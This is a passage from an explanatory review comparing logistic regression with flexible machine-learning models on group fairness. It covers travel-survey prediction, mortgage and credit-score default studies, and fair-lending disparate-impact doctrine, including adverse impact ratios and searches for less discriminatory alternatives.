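Their sensitivity tests fit the memorisation explanation. In these tests, they retrained the network with different numbers of layers, a different method of setting the starting weights, and a batch size (the number of rows the network processes before each update) of 5,000 instead of 500,000.

| Model | Ride-hailing accuracy | Rural–urban gap | Financial-burden accuracy | Race gap |
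| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 77.7% | 62.4 | 64.5% | 35.7 |
| Network, smaller batches | 86.6% | 39.1 | 89.6% | 4.1 |
| Network, two layers | 92.3% | 22.2 | 79.5% | 10.8 |
| Network, three layers | 94.6% | 14.6 | 85.4% | 7.1 |
| Network, other starting weights | 95.2% | 13.6 | 87.1% | 6.6 |
| Network, four layers | 96.6% | 8.9 | 89.3% | 4.6 |

On both tasks, the gap shrinks with every increase in accuracy. This would happen if the networks differed mainly in how much they had memorised, because a model that has memorised nearly every answer makes few errors in any group. A real reduction in misspecification could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right. Across these networks, the gap on ride-hailing ranges from 9 to 39 points, depending on choices that have little to do with fairness.

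Memorisation can't explain the simulation results, because each simulated person is drawn independently. For the survey, a fair test would keep each household's rows together when splitting the data, as later travel studies do. *Functional effects models* (2025) divides the London training data by household, and *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees* (2026) includes splits in which no person or household appears on both sides of the split.

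### Squared and interaction terms

In the simulation, adding squared terms to the logistic regression would have eliminated the difference between the models. The regression would then contain the true formula, so with a million people it should recover that formula and have the same gap as the network.

The survey is less clear-cut, and Zheng and colleagues didn't try extra terms there. Adding every square and pairwise product to the 54 inputs gives 1,539 terms, minus the squares of yes-or-no inputs, which add nothing. The larger regression could capture many curved effects and interactions, but it would have far too few terms to memorise 130,000 households. If it came close to the network in accuracy and gaps, the plain regression's main problem would be missing terms. If it improved only slightly, memorisation would be the more likely explanation, although the network might also be capturing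 patterns that involve more than pairs of inputs.

Other travel data suggest that a deep network improves on plain logistic regression by less than Zheng and colleagues' results imply. Hillel's neural network was only 3 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on the Dutch trips when no person's trips were split between the training and test data. On separate test data from London, logistic regression had a slightly lower loss than the network (0.693 against 0.696), according to the EPFL slides. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning and discrete choice models for travel demand* (2021) found that the data source, the inputs and the number of travel options explained predictive performance better than the type of model did. On the Dutch and London trips, there was probably little misspecification for a network to correct.

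### Downsampling

After weighting to represent the population, only 6.6% of survey respondents cycle frequently. A model trained on such data would predict "no" for almost everyone. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed rows at random from the more common class until it was twice as common as the other. They did this for six of the eight outcomes, but not for the two about travel costs.

Downsampling inflates scores for the rarer outcome, which changes what a cutoff of 0.5 means. Raising the share of frequent cyclists from 6.6% to a third multiplies the odds by about seven, so someone with a 12% chance of being a frequent cyclist gets a score of 0.5. Scores for frequent car use fall instead, because downsampling reduces the share of frequent car users from about 93% to two-thirds. Someone then needs about an 86% chance of being a frequent car user to score above 0.5.

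Much of the 35-point income gap in car use may therefore depend on this high cutoff. A low-income person with an 80% chance of driving often would count as a non-driver. With the full data and a cutoff of 0.5, both models would probably label nearly everyone a frequent driver, and the false-negative gap would be close to zero. In the data balanced by downsampling, predicting that nobody cycles often would be right about 67% of the time, so the logistic regression's accuracy of 69.7% is only a small improvement.

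Whether the gaps would harm anyone depends on how planners use the scores. Zheng and colleagues warn that rural areas could be under-served if agencies rely on the predictions. That would follow if an agency counted the people who scored above a cutoff. Hillel argues against using cutoffs to count trips, because they give the wrong totals. In the Dutch data, one classifier predicted 5,494 public transport trips when people had made 9,300. An agency can instead add up the predicted probabilities. A logistic regression trained on the full survey, with rural residence as an input, would then predict almost exactly the right number of rural bus riders in its training data, even if it gave hardly any of them a score above 0.5.

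### Later transport studies

Later work on fairness in transport has focused more on correcting deep networks than on comparing them with logistic regression. *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* (2023) predicts demand in each area instead of individual behaviour. It measures errors relative to an area's typical demand, so an error of 10 trips counts more in a neighbourhood that usually has 20 than in one that usually has 200.

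Chen, Xu and Peeta (2025), in *Deep learning-based travel choice prediction with provable and adaptable fairness guarantees*, adjust the cutoffs for different groups to keep differences in accuracy within a limit chosen by the agency. They build a statistical test into the limit to account for chance differences between groups. According to Drexel University's *Ethical AI Aims to Make Transportation Planning Work for Every Community*, the researchers used data from the National Household Travel Survey and substantially reduced group differences in accuracy, precision and recall while keeping overall performance strong. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that a deep network can have sizeable gaps on such data, but it doesn't show whether a logistic regression's gaps would be larger.

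*Understanding transit ridership in an equity context* comes closer to comparing model classes. It uses statistical and machine-learning models to predict transit use by low-income people in the Toronto and Hamilton area, and the machine-learning models performed better. That supports using a flexible model to forecast this group's travel. But if the flexible model improved forecasts for everyone else by more, the gap in accuracy between low-income people and everyone else could widen.

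## Loan default: what changes for each group when logit is replaced

Mortgage lenders estimate the chance that each borrower will default, and charge more or refuse the loan if it is high. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied which borrowers would gain and which would lose if US lenders replaced logit with machine learning. They tested a random forest and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, and got very similar results from the two. Both models combine many decision trees and neither is a neural network, so the study shows what can happen when a more flexible model replaces logit, but not what a deep network would do.

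For the 2018 draft of the paper, the researchers merged two sets of records covering 9.37 million mortgages that began between 2009 and 2013. They counted borrowers as defaulting if the borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within three years. The default rate was 0.74% overall, 1.88% for black borrowers, 0.99% for white Hispanic borrowers, 0.71% for other white borrowers and 0.42% for Asian borrowers. The inputs included income, credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the interest rate. The main comparison left out race, which lenders may not use.

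The researchers fitted two logistic regressions. The plain one gives income, credit score and loan-to-value ratio one weight each. The binned one divides each input into ranges, such as 20-point bands of credit score, and gives every range its own weight. The effect of credit score can then curve, but it is still the same at every income. A random forest can also learn that a low credit score matters more when income is low.

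| Model, without race | AUC | Variation in default explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain logit | 0.852 | 2.45% |
| Binned logit | 0.857 | 2.80% |
| Random forest | 0.863 | 3.23% |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so guessing scores 0.5. The forest's advantage over the binned logit is small, but it appeared in all 500 resamples of the test data. Binning three inputs by hand closed over 40% of the gap between the plain logit and the forest. Fuster and colleagues used the binned logit as their main baseline, so their results for each racial group exclude that part of the forest's gain.

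### Who is rated less risky

*Predictably unequal?*, a short summary of the study, reports that the forest rated about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers as less risky than the logit did, compared with about 50% of black and Hispanic borrowers. More than half of all borrowers can receive lower risk estimates because the forest gave a minority much higher ones.

Fuster and colleagues proved that a better model must create both winners and losers. If one model class contains another, and both models minimise squared error, their predictions $\hat P_1$ and $\hat P_2$ satisfy

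$$\hat P_2 = \hat P_1 + u, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(u, \hat P_1) = 0$$

The better model's predictions have the same average as the simpler model's but are more spread out, because the variance of $u$ adds to the variance of $\hat P_1$. This is only a guide to the mortgage results, since a random forest doesn't strictly contain a binned logit.

The proof doesn't show which groups will lose. In the mortgage data, credit scores varied more among black borrowers and white Hispanic borrowers than among other white borrowers. Both groups were also more likely to have a low income together with a low credit score, and the forest's estimates rose steeply for that combination.

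A higher estimate may also be more accurate. Without race as an input, the binned logit gave black borrowers an average default probability of 1.6%, but 1.88% of them defaulted. It gave Asian borrowers 0.6%, but 0.42% of them defaulted. Raising the first average and lowering the second would improve calibration within both groups and widen the difference between them, much as the network did in the admissions example. The 65% and 50% figures therefore show whose estimates fell, not whether the forest makes more mistakes about black borrowers.

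### Flexibility and triangulation

A model without race as an input can still raise a racial group's estimated default risk in two ways. Fuster and colleagues call them flexibility, which means learning more accurately how the permitted inputs relate to default, and triangulation, which means inferring a borrower's probable group from those inputs.

Suppose a lender knows only whether a borrower's income is low, middle or high. Middle incomes are common in group A (80%) and rare in group B (20%), and the rest of each group splits evenly between low and high. The groups are the same size. Two quite different situations would then lead to the same estimates:

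| | Flexibility | Triangulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True default rate, group A | 2% on middle incomes, 5% on others | 1% at every income |
| True default rate, group B | 2% on middle incomes, 5% on others | 6% at every income |
| Linear model's estimate | 3.5% for everyone | 3.5% for everyone |
| Flexible model's estimate | 2% on middle incomes, 5% on others | 2% on middle incomes, 5% on others |
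| Flexible model's estimate if group is an input | No change | 1% for group A, 6% for group B |

Replacing the linear model raises group B's average estimate from 3.5% to 4.4% in both columns. The new estimates are right for every borrower in the flexibility column but wrong for every borrower in the triangulation column, where a low-income borrower from group A gets an estimate of 5% when the true figure is 1%. The lender can distinguish the two cases only by adding group membership to the model and checking whether the predictions improve.

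Fuster and colleagues measured how much of the improvement in accuracy came from adding race and how much from changing the model. Explained variation rose from 2.80% for the binned logit without race to 3.29% for the forest with race. Adding race to the logit accounted for 2% of that increase, and for 3% to 8% of the improvement on three other measures of accuracy. They concluded that triangulation (inferring race from other inputs) could alone explain at most 8% of the improvement, and that flexibility was the main source of the unequal effects. When they switched to the forest before adding race, race accounted for 9% to 23% of the improvement, because the forest can combine race with other inputs.

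These percentages are shares of the gain in accuracy, not of the change in any group's estimates, and the two can differ widely. Black borrowers made up only 2.5% of the sample, so a large correction to their estimates has little effect on overall accuracy. Adding race to the binned logit raised Black borrowers' average estimate by almost a fifth, from 1.6% to 1.9%, while explained variation rose only from 2.80% to 2.81%. The forest was also better than the logit at predicting whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. The study gives good evidence that flexibility produced most of the gain in accuracy, but weaker evidence that it produced most of the racial difference.

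The distinction between flexibility and triangulation affects what a regulator could do. A ban on using race can't prevent the effects of flexibility, which come from differences in income, credit score and other permitted inputs. Fuster and colleagues suggest that where flexibility is responsible, attention should go to the causes of those differences, while triangulation might call for new rules on how lenders use complex models.

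### Approvals and interest rates

To find out how the new estimates would affect borrowers, the researchers simulated a market in which lenders compete and each borrower gets the lowest interest rate at which a lender expects to break even. That rate $R$ satisfies

$$(1-P)(1+R) + P\,\ell = 1 + \rho$$

where $P$ is the estimated chance of default, $\ell$ is the amount recovered per dollar lent if the borrower defaults, and $\rho$ is the lender's cost of funds. If $\rho$ is 4% and $\ell$ is 0.6, a borrower with a 1% chance of default pays 4.4% and one with a 5% chance pays 6.3%. A higher rate also makes default more likely, so for some borrowers no rate breaks even and every lender refuses.

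The first figure in each cell below is for the binned logit and the second for the random forest. Rates are in percentage points above or below the market average at the time.

| | Black | White Hispanic | White non-Hispanic | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 77.7% / 79.3% | 85.6% / 86.4% | 90.3% / 91.1% | 92.4% / 93.3% |
| Average rate | 0.022 / 0.060 | −0.031 / −0.008 | −0.083 / −0.090 | −0.108 / −0.123 |
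| Standard deviation of rates | 0.365 / 0.461 | 0.333 / 0.414 | 0.296 / 0.356 | 0.274 / 0.322 |

Replacing the logit with the forest narrowed the approval gap between black and white non-Hispanic borrowers from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points, but widened the gap in their average interest rates from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 loan, that increase adds about $90 a year to the difference in interest. Which model an auditor would prefer therefore depends on whether the audit compares approvals or interest rates.

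Newly approved borrowers explain part of the increase in rates. Among white Hispanic and black borrowers, the forest approved 3.9% whom the logit had rejected and rejected 2.9% whom the logit had approved. The newly approved paid about one point above the market average. The gap between groups also widened among people approved by both models, because the average rate rose by only 0.01 points for white Hispanic and black borrowers but fell by 0.02 for white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

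Interest rates also became more spread out within every group, most of all among black borrowers. Fuster and colleagues regard this as a further disadvantage for minority borrowers, who would be less certain what rate they'd be offered.

The simulation covers only people like those who had already received a mortgage. The records lacked key details about rejected applicants, so the researchers couldn't estimate how the forest would treat them. The simulation also assumes that lenders bear the risk of default, but most of the loans met criteria set by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that bear that risk.

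### A deep network and trees against a credit score

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached a more favourable conclusion about machine learning. Their model takes a weighted average of the probabilities predicted by a deep network and by gradient-boosted trees, which are trained separately. It uses 79 items from a person's credit file, such as debts, missed payments and recent applications for credit, and leaves out age, income and location. They used records of a million US households from the credit bureau Experian to predict whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years, as 18.4% did. They tested each version of the model on records from two years after its training data.

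They compared this combined model with a widely used commercial credit score:

| | AUC, credit score | AUC, combined model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest-income fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 or over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Minority areas | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other areas | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The combined model was more accurate for every group and reduced the accuracy gaps. It also changed how people ranked, with a higher rank meaning a lower estimated risk. Relative to everyone else, low-income people rose by 4.5 percentiles, people under 30 by 2.3 and people in minority areas by 1.0. By contrast, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found that better models helped borrowers both inside and outside lower-income areas without closing the accuracy gap between them.

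Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the improvement to the model's ability to handle poor data. The credit score was much less accurate for people with "thin files", meaning a credit history shorter than ten years or fewer than three types of credit. In minority areas, the score's AUC was 0.77 for thin files and 0.88 for fuller ones, while the combined model's was 0.87 and 0.90. They present this as evidence against Blattner and Nelson (2021), who argued that sophisticated models would do little for disadvantaged borrowers because of what their credit files contain.

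The result for minority borrowers is less certain than the others. Credit files don't record race, so the researchers counted people as minority if black and Hispanic residents made up more than half of their ZIP code. They also matched some of the files to mortgage records, which do record race, and the result reversed in that sample. Black and Hispanic borrowers fell in rank by an average of 6.5 percentiles under the combined model, and other borrowers fell by 5.2.

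This matches the direction of Fuster and colleagues' finding, which also came from mortgage borrowers, so some of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from the people they cover. Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that having a mortgage raises a person's credit score more than it raises their rank in the combined model, and that this matters more for minority borrowers. But the matched sample also uses a different measure of race, which could have contributed to the reversal.

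### A logit baseline and a credit-score baseline

The two studies also use different kinds of baseline. Fuster and colleagues compared the forest with a reference model trained on the same data, while Albanesi and Vamossy compared their combined model with an incumbent. If $G$ is the gap between two groups under a given model, the change from the incumbent has two parts:

$$G_{\text{new}} - G_{\text{score}} = (G_{\text{new}} - G_{\text{logit}}) + (G_{\text{logit}} - G_{\text{score}})$$

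The first bracket is the effect of replacing a logit with a more flexible model, which Fuster and colleagues measured for a random forest. The second bracket is the effect of replacing the commercial score with a logit trained on the new data. Albanesi and Vamossy measured the sum of the two. Their comparison doesn't include a logit trained on the same 79 items, so it can't separate the two effects.

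The second bracket could be large. Albanesi and Vamossy don't know exactly which inputs the credit score uses or when its developers trained it. They note that scoring companies may impose extra constraints, for example to make the score easier to explain. They retrained their own model each quarter, so it may have had more recent data than the credit score.

The input weights also suggest that young and low-income people would gain, because they tend to have short credit histories and the new model appears to give history length less weight. According to the scoring industry, length of credit history accounts for 15% of the credit score, while Albanesi and Vamossy estimate that it accounts for 8% of their model's predictions. The two percentages are calculated differently, so they are only roughly comparable. A logistic regression could also learn a smaller weight, so this part of the gain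 may not require a network or trees.

The two studies define a winner differently. Fuster and colleagues counted borrowers whose estimated default probability fell, while Albanesi and Vamossy measured changes in rank. If a borrower's estimate falls from 1% to 0.9% while most other people's estimates halve, the borrower wins by the first definition and loses by the second.

### Logistic regression, a network and a hybrid

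Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, provide the missing comparison between a logit and a network on the same credit data. They also trained a hybrid, called findr, which adds the two together and converts the sum $\eta$ to a probability as a logistic regression does:

$$\eta = \underbrace{\beta_0 + x^\top\beta}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{d(x)}_{\text{network}}$$

Left unrestricted, the network could learn some of the linear effects itself, and the weights $\beta$ would lose their meaning. The researchers therefore remove from the network's last hidden layer anything that a weighted sum of the inputs could reproduce. If $H$ holds that layer's values for everyone in the data, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the inputs and a constant, the network keeps only

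$$H^{\perp} = H - QQ^\top H$$

The linear part's share of the variation in $\eta$ shows how close the fitted model is to a logistic regression. In simulated data, this share was 100% when the true formula was linear and 56% when it included curves and interactions.

The researchers used eight public datasets and trained each model from ten seeds. The table shows AUC without any fairness penalty.

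| Dataset | Size | Logistic regression | Network | Hybrid | Linear share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.669 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 40% |
| Taiwan | 30,000 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.774 | 53% |
| UK Credit | 30,000 | 0.712 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 75% |
| Vehicle Loan | 233,154 | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 81% |
| MyHome | 7,000 | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.616 | 94% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 50,000 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.587 | 95% |
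| South German | 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.817 | 0.823 | 96% |
| Thomas | 1,225 | 0.589 | 0.603 | 0.597 | 98% |

The network was much more accurate than the logistic regression on two datasets and within 0.02 of it on the other six. The hybrid's accuracy was close to that of the better of the two on each dataset. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.008 for the network and the hybrid, so random variation in training does not explain the large differences.

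Part of the network's 0.187 advantage on Give Me Some Credit may come from a weak baseline. Medina-Olivares and colleagues rescaled the continuous inputs but did not bin them. A binned logit like the one Fuster and colleagues used could capture some of the curved effects, though not the interactions.

The fairness tests compare borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. The younger group defaulted more often in all eight datasets, for example 11.2% against 6.6% in Give Me Some Credit. In training, the researchers added $\lambda$ times a penalty on the difference between the two groups' score distributions, measured separately among defaulters and non-defaulters. For each outcome, the penalty is

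$$W = \int_0^1 \left|F_{\text{young}}(t) - F_{\text{old}}(t)\right| dt$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of the group with a score of $t$ or less. Among defaulters, that share is the false negative rate at a cutoff of $t$, so $W$ is the average gap in false negative rates over all cutoffs from 0 to 1. Among non-defaulters, it is the average gap in false positive rates. Zheng and colleagues' penalty on travel predictions responds only to differences in average scores, while this one responds to differences anywhere in the distribution.

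The average gap between groups over all cutoffs can hide a large gap at the cutoff a lender uses. In the UK data only 4% of people default, so a well-calibrated model gives most people low scores. The groups will hardly differ at cutoffs above almost everyone's score, and those cutoffs lower the average.

Reducing the gap worsened predictions by widely varying amounts. On the Taiwan data, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 reduced the hybrid's total gap from about 0.08 to nearly zero, but its excess loss rose from about 0.01 to 0.10. On Vehicle Loan, a penalty of just 0.1 reduced the network's AUC from 0.638 to 0.500, no better than guessing. A network that gives everyone the same score has no gap between groups, but a lender can't use it to judge risk. At the same penalty, the logistic regression still had an AUC of 0.595 and the hybrid 0.611.

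The same $\lambda$ can evidently affect one model class more than another, so Medina-Olivares and colleagues also compared the models' losses at equal gaps. On Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit, the network and the hybrid came closer than logistic regression to the best trade-off the researchers found. The three models were similar on most of the other datasets, but on South German, logistic regression reached a small gap more directly.

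This comparison depends on an estimate of each person's true chance of default. With real data, the researchers used the scores of a model trained without a penalty as that estimate and measured the other models' losses against it. If that model was a network, other networks would tend to look better simply because they make similar predictions.

The researchers plotted the gaps against the losses instead of tabulating each model's gap before the penalty. Their results are therefore more useful for judging how much narrowing an age gap increases the loss than for judging whether a network starts with a wider gap than logistic regression.

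The smallest datasets include too few people to settle that question. The Thomas test set has about 245 people, of whom about 19 are 25 or under, and 9 of those defaulted. A different prediction for one of those 9 changes the young group's false negative rate by 11 percentage points. Retraining from ten seeds doesn't solve this problem, because the test set stays the same size.

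## Fair-lending reviews: which model counts as the baseline

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a practice that applies the same rules to everyone but harms one group more, even if nobody intended the harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing the doctrine in 2026, but it remains in federal housing law and in some states. The doctrine matters for audits because the outcome of a case can depend on a comparison between two models.

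Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe the three steps of a fair-lending case. The plaintiff, who may be a rejected applicant or a regulator, shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. The lender answers that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that reasonably meets the same need with a smaller adverse effect.

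A fair-lending case requires a second model only to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The plaintiff shows a disproportionate effect by comparing outcomes for two groups under the lender's own model, and the lender can show a business need by pointing to how well that model predicts default.

### The adverse impact ratio

Lenders usually measure the effect on a group with the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

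$$\mathrm{AIR} = \frac{\text{approval rate in the protected group}}{\text{approval rate in the majority group}}$$

Suppose a lender receives 3,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and its deep network approves 2,160 from A and 540 from B. The approval rates are 72% and 54%, so the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.75. Many lenders aim for at least 0.8, and some use 0.9 internally, but neither figure is a legal limit.

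The adverse impact ratio (AIR) depends heavily on the share of applicants the lender approves. If the lender approved 95% of group A and 90% of group B, the AIR would be 0.95, even though group B's applicants would be twice as likely to be rejected.

The table sets the network beside three other models. All the figures are illustrative, and 5% of approved borrowers default under each model.

| Model (illustrative) | Group A approved | Group B approved | AIR |
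| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent scorecard | 60% | 39% | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression on the network's data | 68% | 51% | 0.75 |
| Network under review | 72% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Alternative network found by search | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |

The network improves on the scorecard, since it approves more people in both groups and has a higher AIR. Its AIR is the same as the logistic regression's, which suggests that the disparity comes from the credit data or the cutoff. It looks worse than the alternative network, which approves 60 more people from group B with the same total of 2,700 approvals and the same default rate.

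The legal baseline is whichever model the lender uses. Only the comparison with the alternative network would help a plaintiff challenge the lender's network, and the lender can't rebut it by showing that its network is better than the old scorecard. If the lender had kept the scorecard, the plaintiff could have offered the network, or even the logistic regression, as the less discriminatory alternative.

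### FinRegLab's four models

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, to test how well commercial software helps lenders find such alternatives. They used credit-bureau records for about 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off debt on any credit card within two years. The records didn't include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses, and compared black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants.

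They trained four baseline models. The logistic regression and a small network used the same 44 inputs, while XGBoost and a larger network used all 652. The last column gives the difference between the two groups' average predicted default rates, divided by the standard deviation of all the predictions. Unlike the AIR, this measure doesn't depend on a cutoff.

| Model | Inputs | AUC | AIR | Standardised difference in scores |
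| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Small network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Large network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Replacing the logistic regression with the small network, which used the same inputs, raised AIR by only 0.02. The large network also looks fairer than the logistic regression by AIR, but it had nearly 15 times as many inputs, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data.

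The cutoffs also differed, because the researchers set each model's cutoff so that the predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5%. That meant approving people with a predicted risk of up to 15% under the logistic regression, 20% under XGBoost and 25% under the large network. When all models used a 20% cutoff, XGBoost approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of the others, an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.72. Three versions of the logistic regression, two of them rebuilt by participating companies, had AIRs between 0.71 and 0.74, so XGBoost no longer had an advantage on this measure.

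The fairer comparison depends on what the lender wants to hold constant. A more accurate model can approve more people at the same default rate, a benefit that is missed when the models are compared at a common cutoff. But the researchers matched predicted defaults, not actual ones, so a model that underestimates risk would approve too many people and have an inflated AIR. This may have helped the large network, whose probabilities fitted the outcomes less well than those of a company's model with almost the same AUC.

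Blattner and Spiess warn that their logistic regression does not represent the models lenders already use and is probably more complex than those models. They also say their finding may contradict lenders' experience with simple models, which developers have refined over decades and checked for fairness at each revision. They refer readers to two 2021 reports by the independent monitor of Upstart, an online lender, for how lenders assess disparate impact in practice.

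Another limitation is that 45% of the training records had no outcome because those applicants had been rejected, so the results may not hold for people whom a new model would approve for the first time.

### Searching for alternatives

Seven companies that sell software for explaining and managing credit models took part in the study, and five of them recommended less discriminatory alternatives. The researchers added open-source tools of their own.

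Some of the recommendations followed a traditional method of dropping the inputs that contribute most to the disparity. For XGBoost, this either reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, or reduced accuracy without reducing the disparity. One difficulty is that other inputs often carry similar information. Reweighting the training data by group had almost no effect, perhaps because the method used only four different weights.

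Automated searches worked better. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, an earlier workshop paper from the same project, describe three of them:

- The researchers' own method trained the model to minimise a weighted sum of its prediction error and the standardised difference in scores. Changing the weights produced a range of models.
- One company combined this approach with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to detect group membership and the main model learns to prevent it.
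- Another search tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using race, leaving a separate team to choose among the resulting models.

On average, the automated searches raised the AIR by about 0.10 and lowered the AUC by about 0.025. For XGBoost at a 20% cutoff, the best results had an AIR of around 0.8, up from 0.72 before the search, and an AUC of 0.85, down from 0.87. The gains persisted in a different set of applicants, 28% of whom were black or Hispanic, compared with about 20% in the original test data.

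Part of the improvement came from approving more people. The fairest XGBoost models from the three searches raised minority approval rates by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and other applicants' approval rates by 2, 0 and 8. They also approved more people who later defaulted. A stricter comparison would hold the number of approvals fixed, as in the illustrative example, so that a model couldn't raise its AIR just by approving more people.

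Whether these models count as less discriminatory alternatives depends on the baseline. A lender using the original XGBoost model could object that an alternative with an AUC of 0.85 is less accurate. A lender using the logistic regression could not, because its model has an AUC of 0.82 and an AIR of about 0.74 at the same cutoff, and the alternative is better on both measures. The lender with the less accurate model would have the weaker defence, even though the two original models had nearly the same AIR at that cutoff.

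### The case for a duty to search

Traditionally, the plaintiff has to produce a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes an argument by Black and colleagues that the firm should have to make a reasonable search for one itself.

The argument starts from model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be equally accurate on average but select different people. If a lender happens to choose a model with a large disparity when an equally accurate one had a smaller disparity, accuracy doesn't justify the difference. The lender is also better placed than a plaintiff to search for the alternative, because it has the data and can compare candidate models before anyone is rejected. A plaintiff may struggle to obtain the data even after suing.

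Laufer and colleagues first asked what should count as an alternative. They then examined two objections a lender might raise. One is that reducing disparity always reduces accuracy, and the other is that finding the best alternative would take too much computation.

### Why measured performance is not enough

Laufer and colleagues show that a proposed model can be useless even if it tests as at least as accurate as the lender's and has a smaller disparity. A court would have to measure accuracy on the lender's old data, because new loans take years to default or be repaid, but it could measure disparity on new applicants. A plaintiff could then propose a rule that approves exactly those people in the old data who repaid, plus everyone in the new data. This rule would have perfect accuracy and no disparity in these tests, but the lender couldn't use it to judge anyone else.

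No court would accept such a rule, but there is no sharp line between it and an ordinary model that has memorised its training data. The usual check, a test on unseen data, may be impossible in court because both sides may already have seen all the data.

Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with a significantly smaller difference in selection rates. A court must use judgment to decide whether an alternative meets this definition, especially when the two models belong to different classes.

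Suppose a lender with little data uses a logistic regression, and a plaintiff proposes a complex network that does better on every measure. The network might be a real improvement, or it might have fitted noise in the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no general rule can determine which. Two logistic regressions with the same inputs would be easier to compare, since neither has an obvious advantage in memorising data. An alternative from the lender's own model class is therefore easier to defend in court.

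Suppose two models look identical during development and the lender picks one at random, but later applications show that the other would have had a smaller disparity. This is a good reason to switch, but it doesn't show that the lender chose badly given what it knew at the time. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct on the data available before deployment, while all the data could be used to decide which model to use next.

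### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

If groups repay at different rates, a perfectly accurate model must approve them at different rates. Laufer and colleagues calculated how accurate a model has to be before this conflict becomes unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness as $U = \mathrm{TPR} - \lambda\,\mathrm{FPR}$, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, with repayment as the positive outcome, and $\lambda$ is the weight on approving defaulters. An equally useful model with no disparity exists as long as $U$ is no higher than

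$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\; \frac{\lambda\, n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1 - b_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their repayment rates, with $b_1 > b_2$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the total numbers of people who would repay and default. To equalize a perfect model's approval rates, one can either reject some people in group 1 who would repay or approve some in group 2 who would default. The formula uses whichever lowers the model's performance less.

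In the FinRegLab test data, about 20% of applicants were in the minority group, and 78% of them repaid, compared with 87% of the others. With $\lambda = 1$, the threshold $U^*$ is about 0.92. The highest $U$ for any FinRegLab model was 0.59, so the difference in repayment rates alone did not force a choice between accuracy and equal approval rates.

The theorem lets the alternative model approve or reject people according to whether they will actually repay, which no lender knows in advance, and make some decisions at random. A real model has only the applicant's data, and in the FinRegLab searches, accuracy fell as the disparity was reduced. The theorem shows that a loss of accuracy isn't always mathematically necessary, but it doesn't show that a lender can avoid one with the data it has.

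The objection about computation is also partly right. Laufer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem resembles choosing numbers from a long list to reach an exact total, where getting close is much easier. Similarly, if the law required an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model close enough to the best one that no alternative would beat it by that amount.

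Real lenders have only samples, but even a crude search can reduce disparity. In one experiment, Laufer and colleagues retrained a random forest up to 100 times on resampled census data and kept the version with the smallest disparity on a separate evaluation set. On average, the chosen model's disparity on new data fell as the number of attempts rose, with no loss of usefulness.

### An audit based on profits

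Coots and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 fintech (financial technology) loans without a comparison model of this kind. They compared the profits from loans to different groups. The idea is that a lender that holds one group to a stricter standard will reject some of that group's profitable applicants, and the loans it does make to the group will tend to earn more.

Suppose a loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $600 if the borrower defaults. A lender approves people in group A if their risk of default is at most 10%, but people in group B only if it is at most 6%. Its riskiest loans then earn an average of $30 in group A and $58 in group B. An auditor can use this difference to detect the stricter standard for group B without building another model.

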